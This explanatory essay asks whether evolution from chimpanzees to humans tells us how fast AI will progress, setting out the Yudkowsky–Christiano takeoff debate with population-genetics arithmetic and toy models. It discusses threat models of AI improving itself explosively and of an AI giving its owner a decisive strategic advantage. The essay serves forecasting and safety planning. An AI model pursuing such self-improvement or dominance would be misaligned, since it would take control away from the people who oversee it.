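# Is natural selection a good analogy for AI training? Evolution as evidence about the pace of AI progress

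## What is being compared, and why does the gap between chimpanzees and humans matter?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. AI training is how engineers make an AI system. Software repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that it scores better on some task. Both processes can turn a design that works badly into one that works well without anyone drawing up a blueprint. Until recently, natural selection was also the only process that had produced anything able to do science or build machines, so it is an obvious place to look for hints about how AI will develop.

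The debate focuses mostly on the last few million years, a small part of the history of life, in which the line leading to humans went from an unremarkable African ape to a species with spacecraft. Some forecasters infer that AI could leap ahead in a comparable way. Others think evolution and AI development differ in a way that undermines this inference. The disagreement goes back at least to 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that year whether AI would transform the world over decades or within a few years, perhaps even hours.

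### Selection, training and takeoff

A mown lawn shows natural selection at work. Dandelions vary in how high they hold their flowers, and part of that variation is inherited. Weekly mowing cuts down the tall plants before they set seed, so after some years most of the dandelions flower close to the ground. An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring, and so of genes, to later generations. Short dandelions have higher fitness than tall ones in the lawn, but tall ones may have higher fitness in an unmown meadow, where long grass shades short plants. Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait affect fitness in a given environment. Mowing puts strong pressure on stalk height and almost none on the exact shade of yellow.

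In AI, the training objective is the numerical score that training improves by adjusting the system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For example, a phone keyboard that suggests the next word scores higher the more probability it assigns to the word the person types next. Large language models are first trained on the same objective, at a much larger scale.

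Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges all the parameters in the direction that most improves the objective locally. Someone adjusting a shower with separate hot and cold taps does something similar when they feel the water, judge which way to turn each tap, turn both a little, and feel again. If θ stands for the parameters and L(θ) for the system's error, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L lists how fast the error rises as each parameter rises, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step.

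Optimisation pressure is the general term for any process that keeps changes which raise a score, whether by selection or by gradient descent. Biologists and AI researchers often speak of evolution "pressing on" or "optimising for" a trait, but this is shorthand, since evolution has no goals. Many of them also picture the relation between possible designs and their scores as a landscape, which is steep where small changes in design have large effects. The argument about chimpanzees amounts to the claim that this landscape is very steep somewhere near human intelligence.

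Progress is continuous when it roughly follows the past trend. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of a human mind) measures the size of discontinuities this way. It finds a modest one in chess programs' ratings in 2007, worth a bit over five years of past progress. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative effects on the world.

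Continuous progress can still be fast. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3 percent a year. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the best-known defender of continuous progress, expects a complete four-year period in which output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. The gradual side of this debate therefore has in mind growth of 19 percent a year, followed by 100 percent. Smooth progress can also feel like a jump to people living through it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, but the same rate of growth later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year and changes everything.

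### The argument and its premises

AI Impacts lists the inference from human evolution to AI under the name "hominid variation". "Chimp–human gap argument" is plainer. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. The human and chimpanzee lineages split recently, by the standards of evolutionary history.
2. The brains and genes of the two species differ only modestly.
3. Their effects on the world differ enormously.
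4. Evolution was pressing on intelligence throughout, before the split as well as after it.
5. AI development resembles evolution in the relevant respect: it too is a process of sustained pressure towards intelligence.

So an AI that has improved steadily for years may at some point gain enormously in power from one more modest improvement.

In a short time, small biological changes led to a huge difference in effects between chimpanzees and humans. This alone would not tell a forecaster much, because selection could have neglected the relevant abilities for hundreds of millions of years and then suddenly favoured them. The argument therefore includes the claim that there was selection pressure for these abilities throughout. It also includes the claim that AI training resembles natural selection, so that the lesson applies to machines. Chimpanzees serve as a stand-in for the common ancestor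 of both species. They have also evolved since the split, so the comparison assumes that they have changed much less than humans in the ways that matter.

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) uses near-complete genomes of six ape species to date the split between chimpanzees and humans to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Parting ways* (D'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) gathers 202 published molecular estimates, which range from 1.3 to 14 million years and average 6.76 million. Pooling only the genome-based studies consistent with the oldest widely accepted fossils on the human side gave 8.0 million years, with an interval from 7.28 to 8.69 million, which does not overlap with the first paper's range. Estimates differ partly because mutations accumulate more slowly in species with long generations, and methods that ignore this make the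 split look too recent. The disagreement hardly matters for the argument, because either date falls within the last 2 percent of animal evolution if we take the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, as its start.

Astral Codex Ten scales this timeline to the history of AI. If the 500 million years that animals have existed correspond to the time since the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, which started the field, then the roughly seven million years from the common ancestor to modern humans correspond to about one year. The comparison is forced, as the post acknowledges, because nothing links the two timescales. But it illustrates what believers in the argument imagine, which is a year between an AI too limited to noticeably affect the economy and one at human level.

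The genetic half of the second premise is less exact than people usually make it sound. The common figure that humans and chimpanzees share about 99 percent of their DNA is based only on single-letter differences in stretches that line up one-to-one. Yoo and colleagues found that, across the species they compared, 12.5 to 27.3 percent of an ape genome doesn't line up this way. Much of the mismatch is in repetitive DNA, and some of it reflects the technical limits of alignment. Even so, slightly more than 1,000 genes, out of 22,000 to 24,000 that code for proteins, appear as gains, duplications or losses relative to humans. A few human-specific genes, such as SRGAP2C, have been linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. The genetic difference can still fairly be called modest, but it isn't negligible.

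The premise looks stronger for brains. The standard human figure is 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it rests on four male brains, which support an average from 73 to 99 billion. The only other comparable study he found, of five elderly women, supports 61 to 73 billion. A common estimate for chimpanzees is about 28 billion. In the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, humans have about 16 billion neurons according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and chimpanzees have about 8 billion according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. The extra neurons seem to be of the same kinds and organized in the same way. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has the same layers as the cortex of other great apes, with the same proportions of cell types in them.

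The gap in brain volume is similar. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts the human brain at about three times the size of a great ape's. Human brains in the two samples that Goriely reviews averaged 1,291 and 1,509 grams, or roughly 1,240 and 1,450 cubic centimetres, which implies 400 to 500 cubic centimetres for a great ape. *Homo habilis*, one of the earliest members of the human genus, lived more than 1.7 million years ago and had a brain of 550 to 690 cubic centimetres. Some parts of the brain grew more than others. By an old anatomical estimate, the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees.

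No comparable number exists for effects on the world, and nobody in the debate asks for one. But the change came in stages. *Homo erectus* probably had some language but no mathematics, and it spread over most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do.

### What Yudkowsky draws from the hominid record

The fullest version of the argument, in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is more careful than the five steps above and reaches the leap by a different route. Yudkowsky asks about returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to build a better mind. He borrows a quantity from nuclear physics called k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. Below 1 the reaction dies away, slightly above 1 it grows at a manageable pace, and far above 1 it explodes.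 The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Nobody can calculate k for minds, so Yudkowsky looks for evidence about whether returns fall off as intelligence rises, starting with the hominids, the apes on the human side of the split.

The later stages of human evolution did not slow down, as they should have if each improvement had required ten times as much selection as the one before. He uses intervals of about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He grants that there is no unit for measuring the cognitive improvement in each interval, but judges from tools, campfires, throat anatomy and brain size, taken together, that cognition improved at a steady or somewhat increasing rate.

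Yudkowsky's more original argument is about brain size. An animal has limited energy to divide among its organs, so selection should settle near the point where an extra unit adds about as much fitness in the brain as in the immune system. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 percent. If further thinking added little fitness, the saving would go to other organs and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. He also argues that if the returns to further thinking fell steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as millions of species use poison and none has monopolised it. This inference seems weaker, because a species that got ahead early could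 also have crowded out its rivals.

One objection is that selection on brains may have grown much stronger along the way, which would explain the quick progress. Yudkowsky concedes that it almost certainly did, since competition between humans depends on brains far more than competition between scorpions does. His answer relies on population genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's fitness from 1 to 1 + s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the number of individuals. For a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000, that means a 6 percent chance and 875 generations, or some 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Halving the advantage halves the chance and doubles the time. Mutations with very small benefits therefore mostly disappear, so the ones that built the human brain must each have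 given a reasonably large advantage, even late in the process.

On this reading, stronger selection implies that the mental gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than a few million years would suggest, because more optimisation went into it. But Yudkowsky allows that if our ancestors competed for mates by seeming even slightly cleverer than their rivals, small gains in intelligence could have led to disproportionately more offspring, and fitness would then overstate the cognitive return.

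He also considers whether the evolution of intelligence depended on an extremely unlikely step. Any species that asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however improbable that was, so the evolutionary record might not show how hard a step was. Drawing on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, he replies that on lucky planets the hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history, so the interval from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to plausibly contain one.

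Yudkowsky argues that at any given level of intelligence, the next improvement should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, because natural selection, unlike engineers, has no foresight. It has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are so hard to evolve, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and work towards it. If evolution met no barrier between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, he reasons, engineers should not expect to meet one there either.

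An upper limit on difficulty does not determine how long each stage will take, as he acknowledges. Engineers could in principle take eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and ninety more to reach the human level, if the early stages were far easier for them than for evolution and the last stage only slightly easier. He would be astonished if this happened, since humans and chimpanzees share nearly all their brain architecture, but that is a judgement about what is likely, and the limit itself does not rule this scenario out.

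Steady pressure on a problem with steady returns gives steady progress. In Yudkowsky's argument, the leap comes when AI takes over the work of improving AI, which he calls folding in the curve. Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a pace that did not depend on how clever they already were, whereas the pace of an AI doing AI research would depend on its own intelligence. A simple model shows why diminishing returns matter so much to his argument. Let P be the total optimisation applied so far and let intelligence be P^a. Under constant outside pressure, P grows linearly, so intelligence grows only polynomially whatever the value of a. If the pressure is instead proportional to intelligence, then dP/dt is proportional to P^a. Growth is still polynomial if a is below 1, but it is exponential if a equals 1. If a is above 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which in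 practice means that growth accelerates until something else limits it. Yudkowsky reads the hominid record as evidence that a is 1 or somewhat higher.

### The brain-scaling variant

A simpler argument relies on brain size rather than economics. As AI Impacts states it, if brain size is the main relevant difference between humans and their hominid relatives, then a larger brain seems to bring a disproportionate gain in ability. By the same reasoning, AI developers should expect disproportionately better systems from adding hardware, which they can do far more easily than a species can evolve a larger brain. Differences among people seem to support this argument. Brain size correlates with measured intelligence, at around 0.3 by Yudkowsky's figure, and fairly small differences in intelligence seem, at least anecdotally, to go with large differences in the ability to come up with new physics.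 AI Impacts reports this argument without accepting it, and the correlation has plausible confounders such as childhood nutrition.

The step from monkeys to chimpanzees illustrates the variant most clearly. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Yudkowsky's view, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons, but the first changed little and the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. These multiples are approximate. With 6.4 billion neurons in the macaque, the figure in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, and 28 billion in the chimpanzee, the first increase was about 4.4-fold. The range that Goriely defends for humans makes the second between 2.2-fold and 3.5-fold. The second step therefore had larger consequences despite being smaller, which if anything helps the argument. Applied to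 AI, the argument implies that developers could enlarge their models by the same factor several times with ordinary results and then once with extraordinary ones, and they could not tell from the size of the increase which to expect.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms rather than its size. He reasons that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. He treats brain growth as evidence that extra brain tissue had become more worth having, but says it doesn't directly show how intelligence scales with size.

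### The premise in dispute

The date of the split and the neuron counts are reliable enough for this comparison. The two camps disagree mostly about whether evolution was optimising for intelligence throughout. Those who think human evolution produced a massive gain under constant optimisation for intelligence tend to expect an abrupt change in AI, probably concentrated in one project. Christiano thinks selection hardly favoured the abilities behind human power until late, and he expects AI to change continuously.

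If selection for intelligence was about as strong among the ancestors of monkeys and apes as it later was among hominids, the fast rise in intelligence at the end would mean that improvements came easily near the human level. If selection was instead slight for most of that time and then rose steeply, improvements could have been getting harder despite the fast rise, because selection may have increased more than intelligence did. In his paper's summary, Yudkowsky describes a steady pressure from natural selection, but in his detailed treatment he concedes that the pressure rose and falls back on the arithmetic of single mutations.

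Even if the biology were settled, people could still disagree about how strong its evidence about AI is. By Bayes' rule, the updated odds that intelligence is easy to improve near the human level equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if improvement is easy, divided by its probability if improvement is hard. Suppose two people agree about the fossils and start at even odds. One who thinks the hominid record is three times as likely in the easy case should end at 75 percent, while one who thinks evolution is so unlike engineering that the ratio is only 1.2 should end at about 55 percent.

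The answer matters because a gradual takeoff would let governments and developers learn from weaker systems before dangerous ones exist, whereas a sudden one would require safeguards to be ready in advance, without a trial run. Even a fast but continuous takeoff would leave little time to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years, people would face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.

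## Why does Christiano think evolution says little about steady progress?

Christiano answered the chimp–human gap argument in a few paragraphs of his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*, under the heading "Humans vs. chimps". Two years later the AI researcher Richard Ngo quoted most of the passage in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and named Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument".

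Christiano thinks evolution was selecting for things other than technological aptitude. On his view, chimpanzees are nearly useless at science and engineering because they were never selected for usefulness, not because millions of years of selection for it failed until humans appeared. He concedes that if evolution had been selecting mainly for technological aptitude, the gap between chimpanzees and humans would count against him. It would suggest that a developer could triple a system's computing power, much as evolution tripled the brain, adjust the design slightly and radically expand what the system can do.

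Yudkowsky had already granted, in 2013, that selection on hominid brains grew stronger over time. Christiano argues that this selection may have favoured abilities that contribute little to technology. For example, intense pressure on apes to keep track of rivals or remember where the fruit is may do little for their descendants' ability to smelt iron.

### What selection favoured

A chimpanzee spends its life finding food, avoiding injury, keeping its place in the group and mating. It hardly ever designs tools, does science or builds on the knowledge of earlier generations. Christiano claims that the abilities needed for these two sets of activities overlap only slightly. He accepts that there is some overlap, since without it evolution would never have produced humans. Simple changes that would make a chimpanzee much better at technology or culture could therefore have been available for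 a long time without evolution making them.

Christiano thinks humans are clearly better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but by a much less startling margin. He suggests comparing that margin with the differences between chimpanzees and gibbons, gibbons and lemurs, or lemurs and squirrels. AI Impacts similarly says that evolution optimises for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. It finds it quite unclear that humans beat earlier hominids at this by an unusual amount, compared with how far those hominids beat less optimised animals. These are informed impressions, since neither Christiano nor AI Impacts supports them with a measurement.

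How useful a skill is also depends on the animal and its surroundings, and both change. Being good at imitation does little for an animal whose neighbours know nothing worth copying, but it helps a lot once they do. Evolution can therefore move quickly from what Christiano calls "not caring about X" to "caring about X". He expects no comparable shift in AI projects because developers will want useful systems all along, though critics dispute how steadily developers will aim for usefulness. He accepts that during a single training run, the skills that would most improve the score often change quickly, but he doesn't think this happens to the machine learning community as a whole.

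An obvious objection is that evolution has always optimised for fitness, and that humans have done far better than chimpanzees by that measure, since there are more than eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Christiano's reply relies on selection's lack of foresight, which Yudkowsky also stresses. A mutation spreads no faster because it would one day help its carriers' remote descendants take over the planet.

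Selection also acts mainly on individuals, whereas much of human power belongs to groups. If one ape in a band of 50 taught the other 49 a better way to crack nuts, it might lose 1 percent of its expected offspring while each pupil gained 2 percent. The band's total gain would equal 97 percent of one member's expected offspring, but the teacher would have fewer offspring than if it had kept the trick to itself. Genes for teaching would become rarer unless the pupils were close relatives or returned the favour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defended Christiano's argument in an exchange with Ngo, asked whether a mutation that gave a monkey a little culture would lead it to have more children. Christiano, in a short summary of his post, describes the ability of human groups to outcompete groups of chimpanzees as almost a fluke, a side effect of benefits to individuals.

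These points fit two slightly different histories. Selection may never have favoured the abilities behind human power, which arrived as a by-product of something else, or it may have begun to favour them late. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* uses the second version, in which evolution at some point started optimising for scientific ability, cultural accumulation or whatever else explains human dominance, and this is why humans are so much better at science than chimpanzees. Both histories undermine the inference from apes to AI. But if selection started late, the last few million years do show how fast these abilities improve under selection, which is very fast by evolutionary standards.

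### How steady selection can look like a leap

Christiano's principle is that progress tends to be smooth on the measure that a process optimises and can be abrupt on other measures. He says that features of human technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. AI Impacts gives a good example, though to make a different point. The first aeroplane didn't fly far, fast or high, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to that width by first building machines slightly larger than an albatross. The width of flying machines could start high because nobody was trying to increase it for its own sake.

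A small model shows how the principle could apply to human evolution. A population has a foraging skill f and a cultural skill c, both starting at 0. Each step adds one unit to whichever skill raises fitness more. For the first 90 steps, fitness equals f. Then conditions change, and fitness equals f + 1.1c. Technology equals c² and doesn't count toward fitness.

For the first 90 steps, a unit of culture adds nothing to fitness, so every unit goes to foraging. From step 91, a unit of foraging still adds 1 but a unit of culture adds 1.1, so every unit goes to culture. The last column shows the results for an optimiser that aims at technology from the start and so puts every unit into culture.

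| Step | Foraging f | Culture c | Fitness | Technology | Technology if it is the target throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 8,100 |
| 91 | 90 | 1 | 91.1 | 1 | 8,281 |
| 95 | 90 | 5 | 95.5 | 25 | 9,025 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 101 | 100 | 10,000 |

Fitness rises by 1 per step and later by 1.1, a difference that would hardly show on a graph. Technology stays at 0 for 90 steps and reaches 100 in the next ten. Technology does not become easier to improve around step 90, but someone who saw only the technology figures, and assumed that evolution had been working on technology throughout, would conclude that it suddenly becomes much easier. An optimiser that aims at technology from the start reaches n² at step n, with no sudden break, and its first ten steps are the same as evolution's last ten.

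The change in conditions doesn't have to be sudden. If the weight on culture rose gradually from 0 and first exceeded 1 at step 91, selection would produce exactly the same results. If the weight stopped at 0.99, the population would never develop technology, although the conditions would be nearly the same.

The model shows that a change of target can produce a leap, but not that this is what happened to our ancestors. Its formula makes the technology curve smooth. Suppose instead that technology stayed at 0 until c reached 8 and then jumped to 1,000. Even an optimiser that put every unit into culture from the start would get nothing for seven steps before the jump. Evolution's record would still be a long flat stretch followed by a jump. The record of technology therefore can't by itself show whether the target changed or the landscape is steep. Yudkowsky argues in rebuttal that the landscape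 is steep whatever evolution was selecting for.

For Shah, Christiano's argument depends on what is being optimised for, not on how skilled the optimiser is. Even if AI developers were as clumsy as evolution, he would still expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging their systems by how useful they were. The argument can easily be read as saying that evolution is a bad designer and engineers are good ones, and Ngo thought this was a fair way to put it. Culture eventually does so much for fitness that one can say either that evolution wasn't optimising for culture or that it was optimising badly for fitness. Shah agreed that the second description isn't wrong but thought it unhelpful because it focuses on the optimiser's skill.

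Shah illustrates this with a hypothetical in which he trains for years as a physicist, then takes up abstract algebra because he needs it for general relativity. His physics background helps him learn it much faster than most beginners. A graph of his algebra ability would show a sharp break, even though his physics ability had risen steadily. It would be strange to call the break an oversight in how he studied algebra, since he had been studying physics. Shah would prefer to drop words like "trying" and "dumb" and talk only about what a process selects for.

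His example also shows how AI could surprise people without contradicting Christiano. If developers ignored some ability for years while related ones improved, that ability might improve abruptly once they started working on it.

### How much the gap should change a forecast

Christiano concludes that evolution is weak evidence about whether AI progress will be continuous. If he is right, forecasters should believe roughly what they would have believed without the comparison to chimpanzees. They could still expect a leap for other reasons.

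He also says that progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear, which needs a separate argument. "Linear" is loose here, since he expects economic growth to accelerate sharply. He argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of AGI would have almost as large an impact. A weaker system should therefore transform much of the world before the strongest one exists. He thinks this reasoning has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

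AI Impacts tried to measure that record by looking for single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress, on measures that people naturally care about. It verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though it hadn't finished looking. It left out jumps from zero to something, because every measure makes one. That exclusion could matter a great deal if general intelligence is a new kind of thing. But AI Impacts argues that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader existing measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Such jumps seem rare, so it starts by assuming that one in AI is unlikely.

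A forecaster who starts with no view about technology in general still has to decide how much weight to give the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano says the prior probability of his explanation of the gap limits how much the gap should change anyone's beliefs about intelligence.

Let G be the observed gap between humans and chimpanzees. Let J be the hypothesis that intelligence is jumpy, so that even a process aimed directly at useful intelligence would leap, and let S be the hypothesis that such a process would make smooth progress. Christiano's story, T, is that evolution wasn't selecting for the relevant abilities until late, if at all. One way for the gap to arise if S is true is through T, so

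P(G | S) ≥ P(T | S) × P(G | T and S).

If the story would make a gap like this almost certain, the last factor is close to 1. P(G | J) can't be more than 1, so the ratio P(G | J) / P(G | S) is then at most about 1 / P(T | S).

Someone who gives the story a prior probability of one half should therefore at most double their odds that intelligence is jumpy, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 67 percent, or 10 percent to 18 percent. If they give the story a probability of four fifths, their odds should rise by at most a quarter, which would raise 50 percent to 56 percent. They can treat the gap as three-to-one evidence for jumpiness only if they give the story a probability of at most one third.

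The limit depends on how well the story explains the gap. Suppose the story has a prior probability of one half, but would lead to a gap this large only one time in five. The odds could then rise tenfold, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 91 percent. The story's prior probability also has to come from what biologists know about selection in apes. Raising it because the story explains the gap well would count the same evidence twice.

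Evolution and engineers optimise for different things, and Christiano thinks this is enough to explain why the gap looks very unlike the normal pattern of technological development. He considers this explanation simpler than inferring that intelligence is very unlike other technologies, because the difference between evolution and engineers was already known.

Christiano thinks his argument still applies to differences among humans, but with less force, because evolution came closer to selecting for technological aptitude in humans than in chimpanzees. He was replying to a reader who brought up John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, whose brain was roughly ordinary in size but who was far better than most people at creating technology.

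He then tried a rough comparison with speed. He found a standard deviation of more than 10 percent in the results of a half-marathon, so a runner four standard deviations above average might be about 50 percent faster. Successive 50 percent improvements in the land speed record took around eight years each. If information technology improves ten times as fast as industrial technology, AI might take less than a year to go from an ordinary person's level to von Neumann's. Christiano admitted that this seemed to undermine his own point and said he no longer thought the analogy was very good.

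### What a chimpanzee-level AI would be worth

Christiano agrees that a fast takeoff would be likely if the AI systems just before AGI were like chimpanzees. Such systems would be of little use, so the world might barely change until a slightly better system transformed it. His argument implies that this won't happen, because developers will optimise their systems for usefulness at that stage too. An AI with roughly a chimpanzee's general level of intelligence would be nothing like an actual chimpanzee and would already be valuable.

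Christiano thinks such a system would be extremely valuable. He estimates that in 2018 it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. He made a similar claim on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he found it quite conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would do those jobs much better than humans. These are guesses, since nobody has built such a mind. AI Impacts concludes more mildly that someone optimising for human-like success should at some point be able to make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that are like humans but somewhat less capable.

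Christiano expects generality, the ability to handle many kinds of problem, to appear early. If it is very useful, developers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it sooner. A wild animal can sacrifice much less for generality because it still has to feed itself and escape predators. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which is otherwise fairly critical of Christiano, gives another reason to expect smooth growth in usefulness. People can do the parts of a job that an AI does badly, so the AI can be very useful without being good at every part.

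AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to the brain-scaling argument. If adding hardware is generally a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers should already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time AI reaches any given level. A leap would then require some other sudden change, such as the discovery of an algorithm that makes much better use of hardware.

This argument is compatible with powerful AI arriving soon. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, agreed that evolution had selected only weakly for general intelligence, and recalled hearing the same point from Yudkowsky. The researcher inferred that AI might become powerful sooner than a comparison with animals suggests, and that "human-level" may be an especially bad description of the threshold that matters. Christiano also expects technological progress to speed up dramatically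 somewhat before AI matches humans. The researcher thought the open question was whether developers would reach powerful AI through a few discoveries that each suddenly let them use their existing computing power much better, or through many small improvements over time.

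## Does optimisation pressure drive both cases?

Christiano's reply depends on evolution and AI developers optimising for different things. His critics point out that both keep small changes that raise a score, and that evolution's small changes added up to something enormous. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* restates Christiano as claiming that our ancestors would have risen far more gradually if selection had favoured culture from the start. The critics doubt this, and think an optimiser aiming directly at a goal would make the same sudden gains, probably sooner.

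### Small steps on steep ground

The blog post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues this in terms of the landscape. A model in training occupies one point on it, and a population occupies a small cloud of points because its members differ slightly. Evolution and gradient descent both have only local information, so they follow the steepest way up from where they are, although evolution would do so exactly only in an idealised, enormous population that could vary in every respect. Reproduction also limits how much offspring can differ from their parents, so evolution takes only short steps. If short steps still produce a sudden rise, the landscape must be steep there. The post calls such places cliffs and infers from the hominids that the landscape of intelligence has some.

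It then argues that aiming directly at intelligence should make rapid change more likely, whereas Christiano expects this to make progress smoother. An optimiser looks for the steepest way up, so it is more likely to meet a cliff than a process that wanders at random.

Yudkowsky gave a similar account in his 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He guessed that when our ancestors got better at modelling other apes, they also got better at modelling themselves, which led to language, then politics, then a greater advantage in outwitting rivals. Chimpanzees never made the first of these improvements. On this account, natural selection worked at a constant rate, but each improvement made the next easier to reach.

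A little geometry shows how much of the landscape argument holds. Let T be technological ability and F be fitness, and let s be the length of one small step through the space of possible designs. A population that steps in the direction that raises F fastest changes its technological ability by about

ΔT ≈ s × |∇T| × cos φ.

Here |∇T| is the steepness of the technology landscape at that point, and φ is the angle between the direction that most improves technology and the direction that most improves fitness. For an optimiser aimed at technology, φ is zero and the cosine is 1. The critics are therefore right that, from the same starting point, a step aimed at technology improves it at least as much as a step of the same length aimed at something else.

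But the same formula is also consistent with Christiano's explanation. If φ shrinks from 89 degrees to 60, the cosine rises from 0.017 to 0.5, and technology improves about 29 times as fast with the same step length and slope. A turn towards technology can therefore produce a sharp rise in the record without any cliff.

"Cliff" is also a strong word for what happened to the hominids. A cliff would take a species from one level to the next in a handful of steps. Seven million years is a small part of animal evolution, but at 25 years per generation it contains 280,000 generations, each of which could take a small step. The speed of human evolution therefore suggests at most a long slope, steeper than what came before. How long AI would take to climb the same slope depends on how far each step of AI development goes, which we can't learn from the hominid record.

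The post points out a further weakness in the claim that direct optimisers find steep routes sooner. An optimiser that can't see far ahead may miss a large jump that comes after a stretch of slow progress. Suppose each step on route A adds 2 units of technology, while route B adds 1 unit per step for four steps and then jumps to 500 on the fifth. An optimiser that aims at technology and looks one step ahead will keep choosing A, and after 100 steps it will have 200 units. A population that selection happened to push along B, for reasons unrelated to technology, would have 500 after five steps. So evolution might have found a jump that gradient descent would miss. To rule this out, a forecaster would need to know how selection for fitness moves a species through the landscape of intelligence, and the post concedes that nobody knows much about this.

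Developers who understand a problem can also jump from one design to a very different one. According to the post, such jumps should make sudden progress more likely than any method that searches only nearby designs would. The post also questions whether developers optimise for intelligence itself, since they have mostly used narrow proxies. It concludes that the hominid record is weak evidence for discontinuous progress, and that the answer depends mostly on what intelligence is like.

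### When did the climb begin?

Sammy Martin, who has written in defence of continuous takeoff, replied in a comment on *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*. Martin wrote that, in Christiano's account, evolution did not optimise for general intelligence until very recently. If so, the long period before the hominids, when intelligence rose little, is irrelevant because evolution was not yet optimising for it. The later rise could have been continuous, and fast only by evolutionary standards.

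This seems right but incomplete. A past rate of progress is a poor baseline if progress in that direction wasn't rewarded at the time. If someone takes up running at 30 and finishes a marathon at 31, we shouldn't measure their progress against the thirty years when they weren't training.

However, the reply also weakens Christiano's case, because without an earlier period of selection for intelligence to compare with, we can't tell from the record whether improvements became easier or harder to find as our ancestors approached the human level. We can tell only that they came fairly quickly once selection favoured them. Martin accepts this and concludes that evolution provides little evidence either way. He suggests listing the developments that AGI still needs and asking, for each, whether its discovery would cause a jump.

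### Handaxes and nuclear reactors

A late start doesn't explain why abilities that evolved for a few purposes turned out to serve so many others. Yudkowsky made this point central to his answer in an online debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Natural selection, he wrote, no more favoured reactor building in humans than in chimpanzees. It favoured people who could chip flint handaxes, make water pouches and outwit other people. Building a nuclear plant takes nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which none of our ancestors had needed. The brain that evolved for these earlier tasks could handle all three with some new ways of thinking but no new biology, so the last part of the rise could go extremely fast.

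For Yudkowsky, chimpanzees are useless as engineers because they aren't general. Natural selection works by adding genes, and in the time available it could add only a limited number to an animal whose existing genes had all been selected for helping it live like an ape. If so many abilities arrived together, some fairly small change to an ape-like brain must produce them all. Natural selection wasn't directed at that change, but the change's existence is evidence about the space of possible minds, whatever was being selected for.

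*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things because it solves one of their problems. Later they evolve a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would bring no further advantage, and they never evolve it. Christiano could take this as support, since selection can fail to produce a simple and powerful change for as long as the environment doesn't reward it. A process that rewarded arithmetic itself would probably find general addition early. But Yudkowsky could point out that general addition solves every remaining sum at once, whenever it arrives. Optimising for the right thing may therefore make a leap happen earlier without making it more gradual.

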